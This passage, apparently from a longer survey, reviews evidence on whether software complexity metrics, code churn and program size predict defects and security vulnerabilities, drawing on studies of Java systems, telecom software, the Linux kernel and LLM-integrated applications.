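Coupling between objects is the number of other classes a class is coupled to, not counting links through inheritance (where one class takes over the code of another). Two classes are coupled if a method of one uses the methods or data of the other. For example, an invoice class that looks up an address in a customer class and a rate in a tax class has a coupling of 2.

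Of these metrics, coupling comes closest to measuring how many parts affect one another, but it counts only direct links. Chidamber and Kemerer pointed out that if A is coupled to B and B to C, A is not necessarily coupled to C. A change in C could still affect A through B, but A's score would not reflect this.

*Breakpoint* (Hariharan, Girit and colleagues, 2025) used a metric called harmonic centrality, which includes indirect links between functions. To score a function, it finds the shortest chain of calls leading to it from each other function in the program, then adds up 1 divided by the length of each chain. A function that two others call directly, and a third calls through one of them, scores 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5. The researchers deleted functions from real Python projects and asked language models to rewrite them. An increase of one standard deviation in a function's length cut the odds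 of success by about 55%, and the same increase in centrality cut them by about 20%. Centrality added very little to the prediction once length was known, which suggests that the most connected functions were often also long.

Process measures describe how people have worked on the code. The main one is churn, which Nagappan and Ball's *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* defines as the amount of change to a component over a period of time. Kraaijeveld's *Exploring Characteristics of Code Churn* (2013) computes it as the number of lines added, modified and deleted between two versions. If programmers add 150 lines to a 1,000-line file, modify 30 and delete 20, its churn is 200. Relative churn is churn divided by another quantity, such as the size of the file. In this example, dividing by the original 1,000 lines gives 0.2.

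Churn depends on the period measured. A file that programmers rewrote three years ago and then left alone has high churn over five years and none over the past month. Two files with identical text can also have different churn, so churn can reveal the years of patching that worried Minsky, which no metric computed only from the finished text can.

### Do branches add anything to lines?

If longer functions have proportionally more branches, cyclomatic complexity is an indirect way of counting lines. Jay and colleagues argued in 2009 that cyclomatic complexity and lines of code have a stable linear relation. They compared the logarithms of the two metrics in files from 2,200 open-source projects and found an R² of 0.73 to 0.83, depending on the programming language. R², which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts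 for. Smoothing the data with medians raised R² to between 0.87 and 0.97.

Landman and colleagues disputed that cyclomatic complexity is redundant with lines of code. They compared the two measures in 17.6 million individual Java methods and 6.3 million C functions, and found an R² of only 0.40 for Java and 0.44 for C. Apart from rare exceptions, a 100-line Java method could have a cyclomatic complexity anywhere from 1 to 40.

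They then repeated the comparison with totals for whole files, and with logarithms:

| What they compared | Java | C | Java, logarithms | C, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single methods or functions | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Whole files | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Files, counting only lines inside methods or functions | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Adding up the scores of the functions in each file can create a strong relation between length and score, even when individual functions show none. If every function is 20 lines long, and half of them score 1 while the other half score 9, a function's length doesn't predict its score. But a file with four functions has 80 lines and a total score of about 20, and a file with forty has 800 lines and a total of about 200. Across files, length predicts the total almost perfectly, because both depend on the number of functions.

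Averaging over groups can have a similar effect. According to Landman and colleagues, Basili and Perricone found no correlation between the length and complexity of individual modules in 1984. When they sorted the modules into five groups by size and averaged the complexity in each, they reported an R² of 0.94 for the five averages. By contrast, when Malhotra and Singh compared the length of 234 Java classes with the average score of each class's methods in 2011, R² was only 0.08.

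The C files in the table have a lower R² than single functions because they contain widely varying amounts of code outside any function, which adds lines but no branches. When Landman and colleagues left that code out, the results for C were similar to those for Java.

Taking logarithms raises R² by reducing the influence of a few very large functions. Half of the Java methods had three lines or fewer, while the longest had 33,850. A curve that fits well on a logarithmic scale can still have large errors on the original scale. For example, Landman and colleagues' curve gives a 100-line Java method a complexity score of about 10, which is of little use if the true score could be 1 or 40.

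The two teams' measurements are compatible, because Landman and colleagues also found a strong relation between length and complexity when they used whole files and logarithms, as Jay's team had. Even for single functions, ranking by length gives a similar order to ranking by complexity, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for Java and 0.83 for C. The relation is much weaker among long functions, with an R² of 0.21 for the longest 1% of Java methods (those with at least 77 lines).

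A complexity score summed over a file or class, such as WMC when it adds up cyclomatic complexities, mostly measures size. For a single long function, the score contains information that the line count lacks, but that information may or may not help to find defects.

### Behaviour stored outside the code

Much of what determines a program's behaviour may be outside its source code. A search program might read the number of candidates to try from a configuration file. Raising that number from ten to ten billion makes the search far stronger, but every metric computed from the code stays the same. Data can matter just as much, like the stored facts in Raphael's question-answering program.

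Prompts, the written instructions that developers give a language model, are also outside the program's logic. A team that keeps its prompts and configuration files under version control can measure their churn, but changing "never" to "always" counts as a single modified line even though it reverses the instruction.

The gap between code and behaviour is widest in trained models. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. In the simplest kind, the unit outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit has two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, both with a weight of 1. With a threshold of 1.5, it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The code is identical, and only a stored number has changed. In a trained network,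 a training program adjusts the weights and thresholds to fit examples, so nobody chooses them by hand.

The code for a layer of such units needs one loop over the units, another over each unit's inputs, and an if statement for the threshold. Its cyclomatic complexity is 4, the same as the averaging function's, however many units the layer has. Yet a layer of 25 units can produce up to 33.5 million different patterns of 0s and 1s, as many as there are routes through McCabe's 25 IFs.

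A program of fewer than a thousand lines can run a language model with billions of weights. Before training, when the weights are random, the model produces gibberish. After training, it may be able to write working software, but the code that runs it has the same length and cyclomatic complexity as before.

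## Do complexity metrics predict where the defects are?

Code with higher complexity scores usually has more known defects. In *Does class size matter?*, Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) studied 23 Java systems totalling about 11,400 classes and 2.5 million lines of code. They compared each class's scores on several metrics with the number of defects developers had recorded in it, and most of the correlations were positive and statistically significant.

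The table gives the results for five of the systems, four from the Eclipse family of programming tools and one search library, Lucene. The figures are Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if the class with the higher score always has more defects and about 0 if scores and defects are unrelated.

| System | Lines of code | Weighted methods per class | Coupling between objects |
|---|---|---|---|
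| Eclipse JDT | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Equinox | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Lucene | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Mylyn | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Eclipse PDE | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Most of these correlations are weak, and neither complexity metric ever beats a plain line count by more than 0.02.

Whether complexity metrics predict defects depends on what "predict" means. A test manager choosing which files to review first only needs a ranking that puts the files with more defects near the top. Forecasting how many defects a file will have is harder, because the number has to be right as well as the order. A programmer deciding whether to simplify a complicated function needs to know whether the complexity causes defects. A metric can rank files well even if the complexity it measures doesn't cause defects.

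### Two hundred and twenty imaginary classes

A metric may track defects only because it tracks length, a problem called the size confound. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, explained it with invented figures for 220 classes, half of them highly coupled to other classes:

| Group | Faulty classes, high coupling | Faulty classes, low coupling |
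|---|---|---|
| All classes | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |
| Large classes only | 90 of 99 (91%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Small classes only | 1 of 11 (9%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |

The association between coupling and faults in the first row comes entirely from class size. The odds of a fault are 91 to 19 for highly coupled classes and 19 to 91 for the rest, an odds ratio of 22.9. But coupling makes no difference among large classes or among small ones. The association appears only when the two groups are combined, because large classes are usually faulty and also tend to be highly coupled.

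El Emam and colleagues argued that almost all earlier studies of object-oriented metrics had failed to control for class size. To find out whether this mattered in practice, they studied 174 classes of a C++ telecommunications framework. Fourteen programmers had written the framework, and other developers were reusing it in commercial switching software. The framework's developers traced failures that users had reported in the field to 192 faults in 70 of the classes.

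For each metric, the researchers fitted a model of the probability p that a class had a fault:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × metric

They then fitted it again with the class's length as a second term:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × metric + c × lines of code

If b shrinks towards zero in the second model, length accounts for the association. The table shows the factor by which the odds of a fault change when a metric rises by one standard deviation, so 1 means no association.

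| Metric | On its own | With length in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class (using cyclomatic complexity) | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Response for a class (its methods plus those they call) | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods a class adds to those it inherits | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Coupling between objects | 1.39 | 1.02 |

Each of the four metrics had a statistically significant association with faults on its own, but not once length was added to the model. Length remained significantly associated with faults, and each additional standard deviation of length multiplied the odds of a fault by between 1.9 and 2.8, depending on which metric was also in the model. Adding the main programmer's identity, which the researchers knew for 159 of the classes, did not change the pattern.

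The study, whose journal version appeared in 2001, became the standard reference on the size confound, but it covers only one system. Two of the metrics also had a rank correlation of 0.88 with length, so there were few short complicated classes or long simple ones to compare. With only 174 classes, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of complexity. El Emam and colleagues also reanalysed another team's data on 32 C++ classes from a different telecommunications system. In that data, several design metrics, such as the number of states a class could be in, were still associated with defects after they allowed for length.

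### If complexity makes the code longer

Statisticians control for a third factor when it comes before the two they are comparing. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that class size doesn't meet this condition, because nobody can measure it earlier than many of the design metrics. Evanco also warned that adding size can make a defect model internally inconsistent.

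Suppose a programmer has to handle twenty special cases in a class, which adds twenty branches and sixty lines. Every line brings a small chance of a mistake, so the special cases cause extra defects by adding lines. A model that holds the number of lines fixed would show no effect of the branches, although leaving out the special cases would have prevented those defects.

A complexity metric that loses its association with defects once the model accounts for code length could still measure something that causes them. But that doesn't make it a better predictor. If a line count contains the same information, a team that wants to rank code by defect risk may as well count lines. Holding length fixed is also still the right way to test the everyday claim that complicated code is worse than simple code.

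Later researchers examined whether size might be a mediator, an intermediate step linking complexity metrics to defects. According to Tahir and colleagues, a 2014 study of six open-source systems by Zhou and colleagues found that size did mediate the association between object-oriented metrics and faults. Tahir's team then repeated the analysis on their 23 systems with a statistical method they considered more reliable. They split each metric's association with defects into an indirect part, through length, and a direct part.

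They described their results as mixed. Size consistently mediated the association only for coupling, in 13 of the 23 systems. For weighted methods per class, it did so in only a few.

But this count understates the role of size because of how Tahir and colleagues scored the results. In Mylyn, a task-management tool for Eclipse, each additional point on "response for a class" went with about 0.0017 more defects. The part of this association that ran through length was also about 0.0017, and the direct part was practically zero, so size accounted for the entire association, as in El Emam's study. Tahir and colleagues did not count this as full mediation, because their procedure required the direct part to be significant too. Four of the six metrics tested in Mylyn lost their direct association with the number of defects in this way, as did two of the six in Xerces, a program for reading XML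 files.

On this reading, the 13 systems weakly support coupling as a predictor of defects. Coupling was still somewhat associated with defects in each of them after the researchers took length into account. In Mylyn, a little over a fifth of the original association remained.

None of these studies can show that complexity causes defects, because the researchers did not choose how complex each program was. Experiments come closer, in which researchers write the same program in several ways and time programmers as they modify each version. El Emam and colleagues reviewed several such experiments on inheritance between classes. Daly and colleagues found that a C++ program with three levels of inheritance took significantly less time to modify than an equivalent program with none, while a program with five levels took somewhat longer, but not significantly. In two later experiments with Java,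 the versions with inheritance mostly took longer. The later team attributed the disagreement to the number of methods a programmer had to trace to do the task, which was much higher in their programs, rather than to the depth of inheritance itself.

This is decent evidence that some kinds of structure make code slower to change. It is plausible that code that is harder to follow is also wrong more often, but that is an inference, because the experimenters measured time and not defects.

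### Modules that fail in testing and modules that fail in use

Testing reveals most of a project's known defects, but users only care about the ones it misses. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) has data on both from two releases of a large commercial telephone switching system. The samples contained 140 modules with 1,669 faults from the first release and 246 modules with 3,646 faults from the second. The data include each module's length, cyclomatic complexity and several other metrics, as well as the number of faults found in it at each of four stages, the last of which was operation.

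*What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, an online summary from 1999, reports that about 20% of the modules contained 60% of the faults discovered before release, and about 20% contained 80% of those discovered in operation. Faults were concentrated in these modules even though they didn't make up most of the code.

Cyclomatic complexity did not explain the concentration of faults either. It was no better than the number of lines of code at identifying the modules with many faults, before or after release, and the two metrics were closely correlated. There was some weak support for a metric based on the signals a module exchanges with other modules.

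Most surprisingly, almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then had almost none in operation. Most of the modules that did cause trouble for users had shown few or no faults in testing. Researchers had often considered a complexity metric valid because it correlated with faults found in testing, but reviewers who relied on such a metric in this system could easily have focused on the wrong modules.

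Fenton and Neil (1999) suggested in *Software Metrics and Risk* that most modules with many faults before release and few afterwards had simply been tested very well. A module that nobody runs will also show no faults, however many it contains. The number of known defects therefore depends on how many mistakes the programmers made, how hard the testers looked and how much people use the code. A complexity metric can at best help predict the first of these.

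They built this reasoning into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each. When they entered a module with fewer than 10 faults before release and 30 to 40 after, the most likely explanation became very little testing and very heavy use. For a complex, heavily tested module where testers had found 30 to 40 defects, the network predicted that about 13 remained and that about 5 would show up in normal operation. The probabilities came partly from expert judgement, so these figures illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

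Two teams have since repeated Fenton and Ohlsson's study. Both found that modules with many faults before release tended to have many afterwards as well, the opposite of the original result. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) examined three telecommunications projects for consumer products. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) examined five releases of an Ericsson switching product. Each release had 71 to 302 modules and 1,523 to 5,369 faults.

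Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. Galinac Grbac and colleagues counted faults from site tests as post-release faults, although these tests came before the product went into operation. Andersson and Runeson suggested that some modules are more central to a system's architecture and so stay prone to faults throughout their lives. Differences in testing could also explain the disagreement, since the data in the first two studies did not include testing effort. A team's worst modules will look good in operation if the team tests them until they are clean, but they will probably still be the worst if it spreads its effort evenly. The reversal is therefore not a general law, but it is a reason to be careful about relying on test results.

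The replications provide less evidence about complexity metrics. Andersson and Runeson lacked the data to test whether these metrics predicted faults better than size did. Galinac Grbac and colleagues concluded that size measures were not useful for predicting which modules were prone to faults. Line count, which complexity metrics have repeatedly failed to outperform, is therefore not always a good predictor itself.

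### Who changed the code, and how often

A project's records can also help predict defects. They show, for example, how often programmers have changed a file and how many people have worked on it. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies that used such records. In 2000, Graves and colleagues found that in a telephone switching system of 1.5 million lines, the number of past changes to a module predicted its future faults better than any metric computed from the code. In 2009, Hassan found that in six large open-source projects, how the changes were spread over time predicted faults better than the number of changes did.

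Microsoft's researchers reached similar conclusions about Windows. Nagappan and Ball reported that relative churn was a good predictor of defect density in Windows Server 2003, while absolute churn was a poor one. Their set of relative measures distinguished fault-prone program files from the others with 89% accuracy. In 2011, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues found that the number of people who had contributed to a component strongly predicted its failures before and after release.

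Change history can reflect unclear requirements as well as the years of patching that worried Minsky. But a link between past changes and later defects doesn't show that changing code causes the defects. Programmers may change a module often because its job is difficult, because customers rely on it heavily, or because it was faulty from the start and they keep repairing it. A newly written function also has no change history to base a prediction on.

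Xu and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Zhou and colleagues, which covered 72 studies in which researchers trained a defect-prediction model on some projects and applied it to another. Zhou and colleagues compared the published models with a simple rule that puts the longest modules first for review. The rule did as well as most of the sophisticated models, or better.

This doesn't necessarily make the rule a good way to allocate reviewers' time. Suppose a 2,000-line file has four defects and four 200-line files have one each. The rule puts the long file first, but a team that read the four short ones would find just as many defects in 800 lines. Whether a ranking is useful depends on whether modules take the same effort to review regardless of length, and longer ones usually take more.

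### Prompts, memory and 52 metrics

In July 2026, Xu and colleagues extended the question to applications built around language models, whose prompts ordinary metrics ignore. They studied 118 components from 18 open-source projects. A typical component was a class that combined a prompt with tools for the model to use, and half of the components had no more than 200 lines of code. The researchers computed 52 metrics for each component, 11 traditional and 41 new.

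They compared the metrics with three outcomes from the projects' change records: the number of elements in the component that had needed two or more bug fixes, the number of different months in which programmers had changed the component, and the number of people who had changed it. For each metric and outcome, they calculated a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities are related after accounting for a third, here the logarithm of the number of lines. A metric passed only if its correlation was statistically significant for all three outcomes.

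Ten of the 52 passed. The table gives average correlations over the three outcomes for some of the metrics, before and after allowing for length.

| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Halstead volume | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Response for a class | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Share of prompt instructions with a condition such as "if" | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Number of places that call the language model | 0.38 | 0.38 |
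| Number of memory attributes | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A memory attribute is a stored item whose name contains a word such as "memory", "history" or "state". One component in the study had four, including one for its current context and one for its memory of earlier steps.

Xu and colleagues concluded that the useful metrics count how many different things a component has to manage, while the others mostly measure its size. Of two components of the same length, one may have three memory attributes and the other thirty. This reading is reasonable, but small differences in how attributes are counted change the result a great deal. The number of attributes a component used while running kept a correlation of 0.33, while the traditional count, which includes only attributes set up when the object is created, had a correlation of −0.20.

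The figure of 0.06 for cyclomatic complexity also combines different results for different outcomes. The correlation was practically zero for the number of months and the number of people, but 0.19 for repeated bug fixes, the outcome closest to defects. That is just above the threshold for statistical significance, so the number of branches may still help a little in predicting where bugs recur, even in code of the same length. The number of memory attributes correlated much more strongly with repeated bug fixes, at 0.45.

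All three outcomes measure maintenance effort, not failures in use. Dozens of people may change a component in a popular project to add features, even if it never fails. The researchers chose these change records because they wanted objective evidence instead of people's opinions of how complex a component was.

A further test used 20 components from six other projects. The number of memory attributes again had a correlation of 0.40, while the correlation for cyclomatic complexity became negative. With so few components, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the result for memory attributes is encouraging but only weak confirmation. The number of places that call the language model, the second-best metric in the main study, was not among the four new metrics that Xu and colleagues listed as still having a positive association. Newer frameworks often put these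 calls inside other functions, where a tool that searches the text for them doesn't find them.

### The methods that keep breaking

If complexity metrics can identify defective code in advance, they should at least identify the worst of it. Friesen, Morton-Salmon and colleagues (2025), in *The Repeat Offenders*, looked for Java methods that programmers had to fix more than once. They started with 1.25 million methods from 98 open-source projects. To compare methods over the same length of time, they kept only the 691,610 methods, from 92 projects, that were at least five years old, and looked only at each method's first five years.

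The researchers identified bug fixes from programmers' descriptions of their changes. These descriptions are often vague, and a single change may touch many methods of which only one was faulty, so they used three definitions of a bug fix. Under the loosest, 6.63% of methods were repeat offenders, and in about half of the projects these methods accounted for at least three quarters of all bugs. The middle definition required clearer wording and no more than five modified methods, which left 1,195 repeat offenders, or 0.17% of methods. The strictest accepted only changes to a single method, which left 287.

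Methods with repeated defects were already longer, more complex and harder to read than other methods when programmers first added them. Under the middle definition, the difference was large on 13 of the 14 metrics. These comparisons did not control for length, so they don't show that complexity mattered apart from size.

These differences were not enough for useful predictions. Friesen and colleagues trained five kinds of machine-learning model on the 14 metrics, each time leaving out one project and testing the model on it. In the results they showed, the models found more than half of the repeat offenders in about 90% of projects. But in about three quarters of projects, fewer than one in four of the methods the models flagged were repeat offenders.

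A large part of the problem is that repeat offenders are rare. Suppose a project has 100,000 methods, of which 170 are repeat offenders, and a model catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It will flag 136 repeat offenders and 9,983 other methods, so about one warning in 74 will be right. Two groups can therefore differ greatly on average, and the difference can still be nearly useless for picking out members of the smaller group.

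The researchers then read 265 of the worst methods, after discarding 22 that they had labelled wrongly. They judged that 58.5% had confusing control flow, meaning many or deeply nested conditions, and that 35.1% were abnormally large. They found no distinctive or recurring visual feature in about a third. But they read no ordinary methods for comparison, and they knew that the methods they were reading had been faulty, which may well have made the code look more confusing.

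The reading also showed that more than 45% of the bugs in these methods came from later changes, which is one reason no metric computed on the first day could have worked well.

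## Do larger programs have more defects per line, and more security flaws?

Larger programs nearly always have more defects in total, but they don't necessarily have more per line. Suppose a 10,000-line booking program has 50 known defects and a 200,000-line one has 600. The larger program's defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines, is 3, compared with 5 for the smaller one.

If the size of a program made its programmers more careless or confused, larger programs should have more defects per line. In version 3.0 of the programming tool Eclipse, the largest 20% of programs had about 61% of the defects that users and developers reported in the six months after release, according to *The Distribution of Program Sizes and Its Implications* (2009). That share alone doesn't show that larger programs had more defects per line, because if they also held 61% of the code, their rate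 was average.

Published estimates of defect density vary widely. *Quality of Open Source Systems from Product Metrics Perspective* (2015) lists estimates of 23, 12, and 1 to 25 defects per thousand lines. Estimates vary partly because researchers define density differently. Some divide the defects from all releases by the size of the last release, and others divide by the number of lines that programmers changed.

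When defects are counted matters even more. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) reports 4.90 defects per thousand lines for a Java application during testing and 0.089 after release, though the second figure is based on only two defects. Comparing one program's testing record with another's release record could therefore show a fiftyfold difference between two equally good programs.

### Is there a best size for a module?

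In the 1990s, several researchers reported that medium-sized modules had the lowest defect density, an idea critics named the Goldilocks Conjecture. Sheffield Hallam University's *Component size* describes the best-known version, in which Les Hatton put the optimum at about 200 to 400 lines. Malaiya (2000), in *Module Size & Defect Density*, listed similar findings, including Withrow's minimum near 200 lines. One explanation is that very small modules need many connections to other modules, and programmers make mistakes in those connections.

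A curve like this can appear even if programmers make mistakes at the same rate everywhere. Suppose every line has a 0.5% chance of containing a defect, or 5 defects per thousand lines on average. About 90% of 20-line modules will have no defects, but one with a single defect will have a density of 50 per thousand. If a researcher studies only modules with known defects, the 20-line modules will average about 52 defects per thousand lines and the 1,000-line modules about 5.

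Including the defect-free modules removes that distortion, but the curve can still mislead. Density is defects divided by length, so any part of the defect count that doesn't grow with length makes short modules look bad. Suppose a module of L lines has, on average, this many defects:

1 + 0.005L + 0.000025L²

| Lines | Defects | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 | 26 |
| 200 | 3 | 15 |
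| 800 | 21 | 26 |

Defect density is lowest at 200 lines, even though the number of defects rises smoothly with length and nothing special happens at that point. The 1 at the start of the formula could be a real effect. If each module brings its own risky connections, splitting a module in two would add defects. But the 1 could also come from record-keeping, for example if programmers log one faulty interface against every module that uses it. The density curve looks the same in both cases, so a designer can't use it to decide whether to merge small modules.

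*The optimal class size for object-oriented software* (2002) traced the supposed optimum to a mathematical artefact of this kind. It also looked for a class size above which faults suddenly become more common, and found none in any of three systems, two written in C++ and one in Java. *New Directions* reports no evidence that small modules had a lower or higher fault density than large ones in the telephone switching system that Fenton and Ohlsson studied.

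*Thresholds for size and complexity metrics* (2016) studied a very large set of mostly Java projects and found that files with the riskiest size and complexity scores were more likely to contain a defect but had a lower defect density. The arithmetic above could also account for part of the lower density. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that defects per line increase as a file grows.

### Seventeen years of Linux

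Defect records depend on how hard people looked for defects, which makes it difficult to compare a program with its earlier, smaller versions. Researchers can avoid this problem with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, because every version is public and they can run the same automatic checks on all of them.

For *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), Chou, Yang and colleagues ran twelve checkers on 21 versions released over seven years. Each checker looked for violations of one rule, such as "do not use freed memory". The researchers then divided the number of violations by the number of places where a programmer could have broken the rule.

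By this measure, device drivers had error rates up to three to seven times as high as the rest of the kernel. The largest quarter of functions had two to six times the error rate of the smallest quarter. An error rate is better evidence for the everyday claim than a raw count because it adjusts for the greater number of opportunities for error in a long function.

Fault rates did not rise steadily with function size, however. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2014), which extended their 2011 study, repeated the analysis on the last version in the 2001 study. The team wrote their own versions of the checkers because the originals were not public. When they divided the functions into four equal groups, the group with the largest functions, from 61 to 1,286 lines, again had the highest fault rate. When they divided the long functions more finely, the rate peaked at 1.05% for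 functions of 72 to 137 lines and fell to 0.77% for longer ones. The shortest functions had a rate of 0.49%.

The trend over time changed direction:

| Versions | Change in code size | Change in faults | Change in faults per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.4.1 (1994–2001) | more than 17 times as large | more than 33 times as many | roughly doubled |
| 2.6.0 to 3.0 (2003–2011) | up 160% | up 12.5% | down 57% |

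Each row uses one set of checkers throughout, Chou's in the first and Palix's in the second, so counts aren't directly comparable between rows. Palix and colleagues found fewer than 90 faults per million lines by version 3.0.

Programmers introduced these faults at a growing rate, but the rate at which they removed them grew slightly faster, and in many versions they removed more than they added. The Btrfs file system had 36 of them when it joined the kernel in version 2.6.29, and 6 remained in version 3.0. Drivers, which had attracted a lot of attention after the 2001 study, no longer had an above-average fault rate. The fault density of a growing program therefore depends on how quickly programmers repair code as well as how quickly they add it.

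These checkers detect only fairly simple mistakes in the source code. Faults in the kernel's design, or in how its parts work together, may have followed a different trend.

### Large changes and long-hidden bugs

Kernel programmers usually label a bug fix with the earlier change that caused the bug. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) used these labels to measure how often fixes themselves needed fixing within two years. Nicholas Beale directed the study, and the AI model Claude Fable 5.2 and its predecessor analysed the data. The table covers some of the 101,161 fixes from 2014 to 2024. The last column is the third divided by the second.

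| Lines changed | Average size in lines | Later fixes per change | Later fixes per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.7 | 0.023 | 13.5 |
| 11–20 | 14.8 | 0.094 | 6.4 |
| 81–160 | 109 | 0.351 | 3.2 |
| 321–1,000 | 453 | 0.631 | 1.4 |

The expected number of later fixes grew roughly as the size of the change to the power of 0.7. Doubling a change therefore multiplied the expected number of fixes by about 1.6, so larger changes had fewer expected fixes per line. Beale noted that one fix may repair several defects and that reviewers may examine large changes more carefully.

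Defects in large changes may also be harder to find. When people began searching the kernel much more intensively in 2026, the exponent rose by about 0.24 in the kernel's core areas but not in drivers. Large changes may have looked safer than they were because some of their defects had been missed.

Many Linux kernel bugs stay hidden for years. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 bugs and found an average of 2.1 years between the change that introduced a bug and the fix. A minority of very old bugs raise that average, and the median was only 0.7 years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?*. One buffer overflow, a mistake that lets a program write past the end of its allotted memory, lasted 20.7 years. Race conditions, where the result depends on which of two activities finishes first, lasted more than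 twice as long as other bugs, according to Qu's *Who Writes the Bugs?* (2026).

Developers tend to fix a bug much faster once it causes a visible crash. *SoK* (2026) examined 6,946 fixed bugs that syzbot, an automated testing system, had found by feeding the kernel unusual inputs. The median time from the first crash to a patch was 35 days, although 13% took more than a year. This suggests that long-lived bugs go unnoticed for most of their lives.

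Bug lifetime figures count only bugs that have been found, so they can rise when detection improves. The median age of security bugs fixed in the kernel was 3.1 to 3.4 years from 2022 to 2025, and 4.9 years in 2026. According to Beale, the share older than ten years rose from about 16% to 25%.

### Is complexity the enemy of security?

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for example to read private data or take control of a computer. Security experts have long warned that complex software has more vulnerabilities, and the claim is still popular. In November 2026, a blog post from the security company KnowBe4, *100,000+ New Vulnerabilities This Year and Most Will Be Zero-Days Exploited Faster*, called complexity "the antithesis of security".

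Larger programs may be less secure for several reasons. More code contains more mistakes, and more features give attackers more entry points, such as network connections and file formats. More settings create more combinations to check, and a program with 20 on/off settings has over a million. An attacker may need only one flaw, so defenders have to find them all.

The total number of defects can matter more for security than the number per line. If one defect in 50 is exploitable, the small booking program has one vulnerability and the large one has twelve, even though the large one has fewer defects per line.

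But the argument applies only to flaws that attackers can reach. A million-line program that accepts input only through one well-protected interface could be safer than a short script that runs any code strangers send it. Some complexity also exists to keep attackers out. For example, a check that rejects inputs too long for the available memory adds a branch. Deleting that check would lower the function's cyclomatic complexity but allow a buffer overflow.

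*Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) tested whether these three kinds of metric can locate vulnerable code in the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel. Models that combined all three identified more than 80% of the files with known vulnerabilities and wrongly flagged fewer than 25% of the others.

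Vulnerable files, like methods that need repeated fixes, are rare, so most warnings would still be false alarms. If 300 of a project's 10,000 files are vulnerable, a model at those limits would flag 240 of them along with 2,425 others, so only about one warning in eleven would be correct. The result can't be credited to complexity alone, since the models also used the history of the code and of the people who changed it.

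In *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010) found the opposite pattern in Windows Vista. Models based on traditional measures, including complexity and churn, were usually right when they flagged a program file, but they missed most of the vulnerable ones. Models based on dependencies between files found considerably more of the vulnerable files but also produced more false alarms. The results may differ from those for Firefox and Linux partly because some teams' models flagged files more readily than others.

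Both teams could count only vulnerabilities that somebody had found. Files that looked like false alarms in 2011 may well have contained flaws that nobody discovered until years later, which would make the models better than they seemed. But if security researchers preferred to inspect large, complicated files, the known vulnerabilities would be concentrated there even if vulnerabilities overall were not.

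### A hundred thousand vulnerabilities

In 2026, the number of recorded vulnerabilities rose far faster than the amount of software could have. Most public counts use CVEs, numbered entries in a shared international catalogue. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI-assisted searching.

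Microsoft's figures rose even more steeply. The company fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*) and 1,093 in November (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier it had averaged around 100 a month. Microsoft attributed the increase to language models that find bugs, and Windows did not become ten times as large or as complex in that year.

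The Linux kernel gives the clearest evidence, because Beale could follow code of known age. From 2018 to 2025, code of any given age needed fixes at a nearly constant rate. By the third quarter of 2026, code more than six months old needed fixes at about three times that rate, after an adjustment for better record-keeping. The rise was largest in older code. In the six months to September, changes made five to ten years earlier mostly needed four to six times as many fixes as normal.

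A change made in 2018 can't have gained new mistakes since then, although later changes around it can make a harmless mistake harmful. The rise therefore mostly reflects better detection. Beale considers AI the likely but unproven cause. Contributors disclosed AI assistance in about 30% of the fixes to old code that quarter, and many of the other fixes came from first-time kernel contributors.

CVE counts also change for reasons other than AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions organisations clearing their backlogs and researchers examining open-source projects that few had looked at before. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, dips in published counts often occur because staff are on holiday or ill. The forecast in that title was overtaken well before the end of the year.

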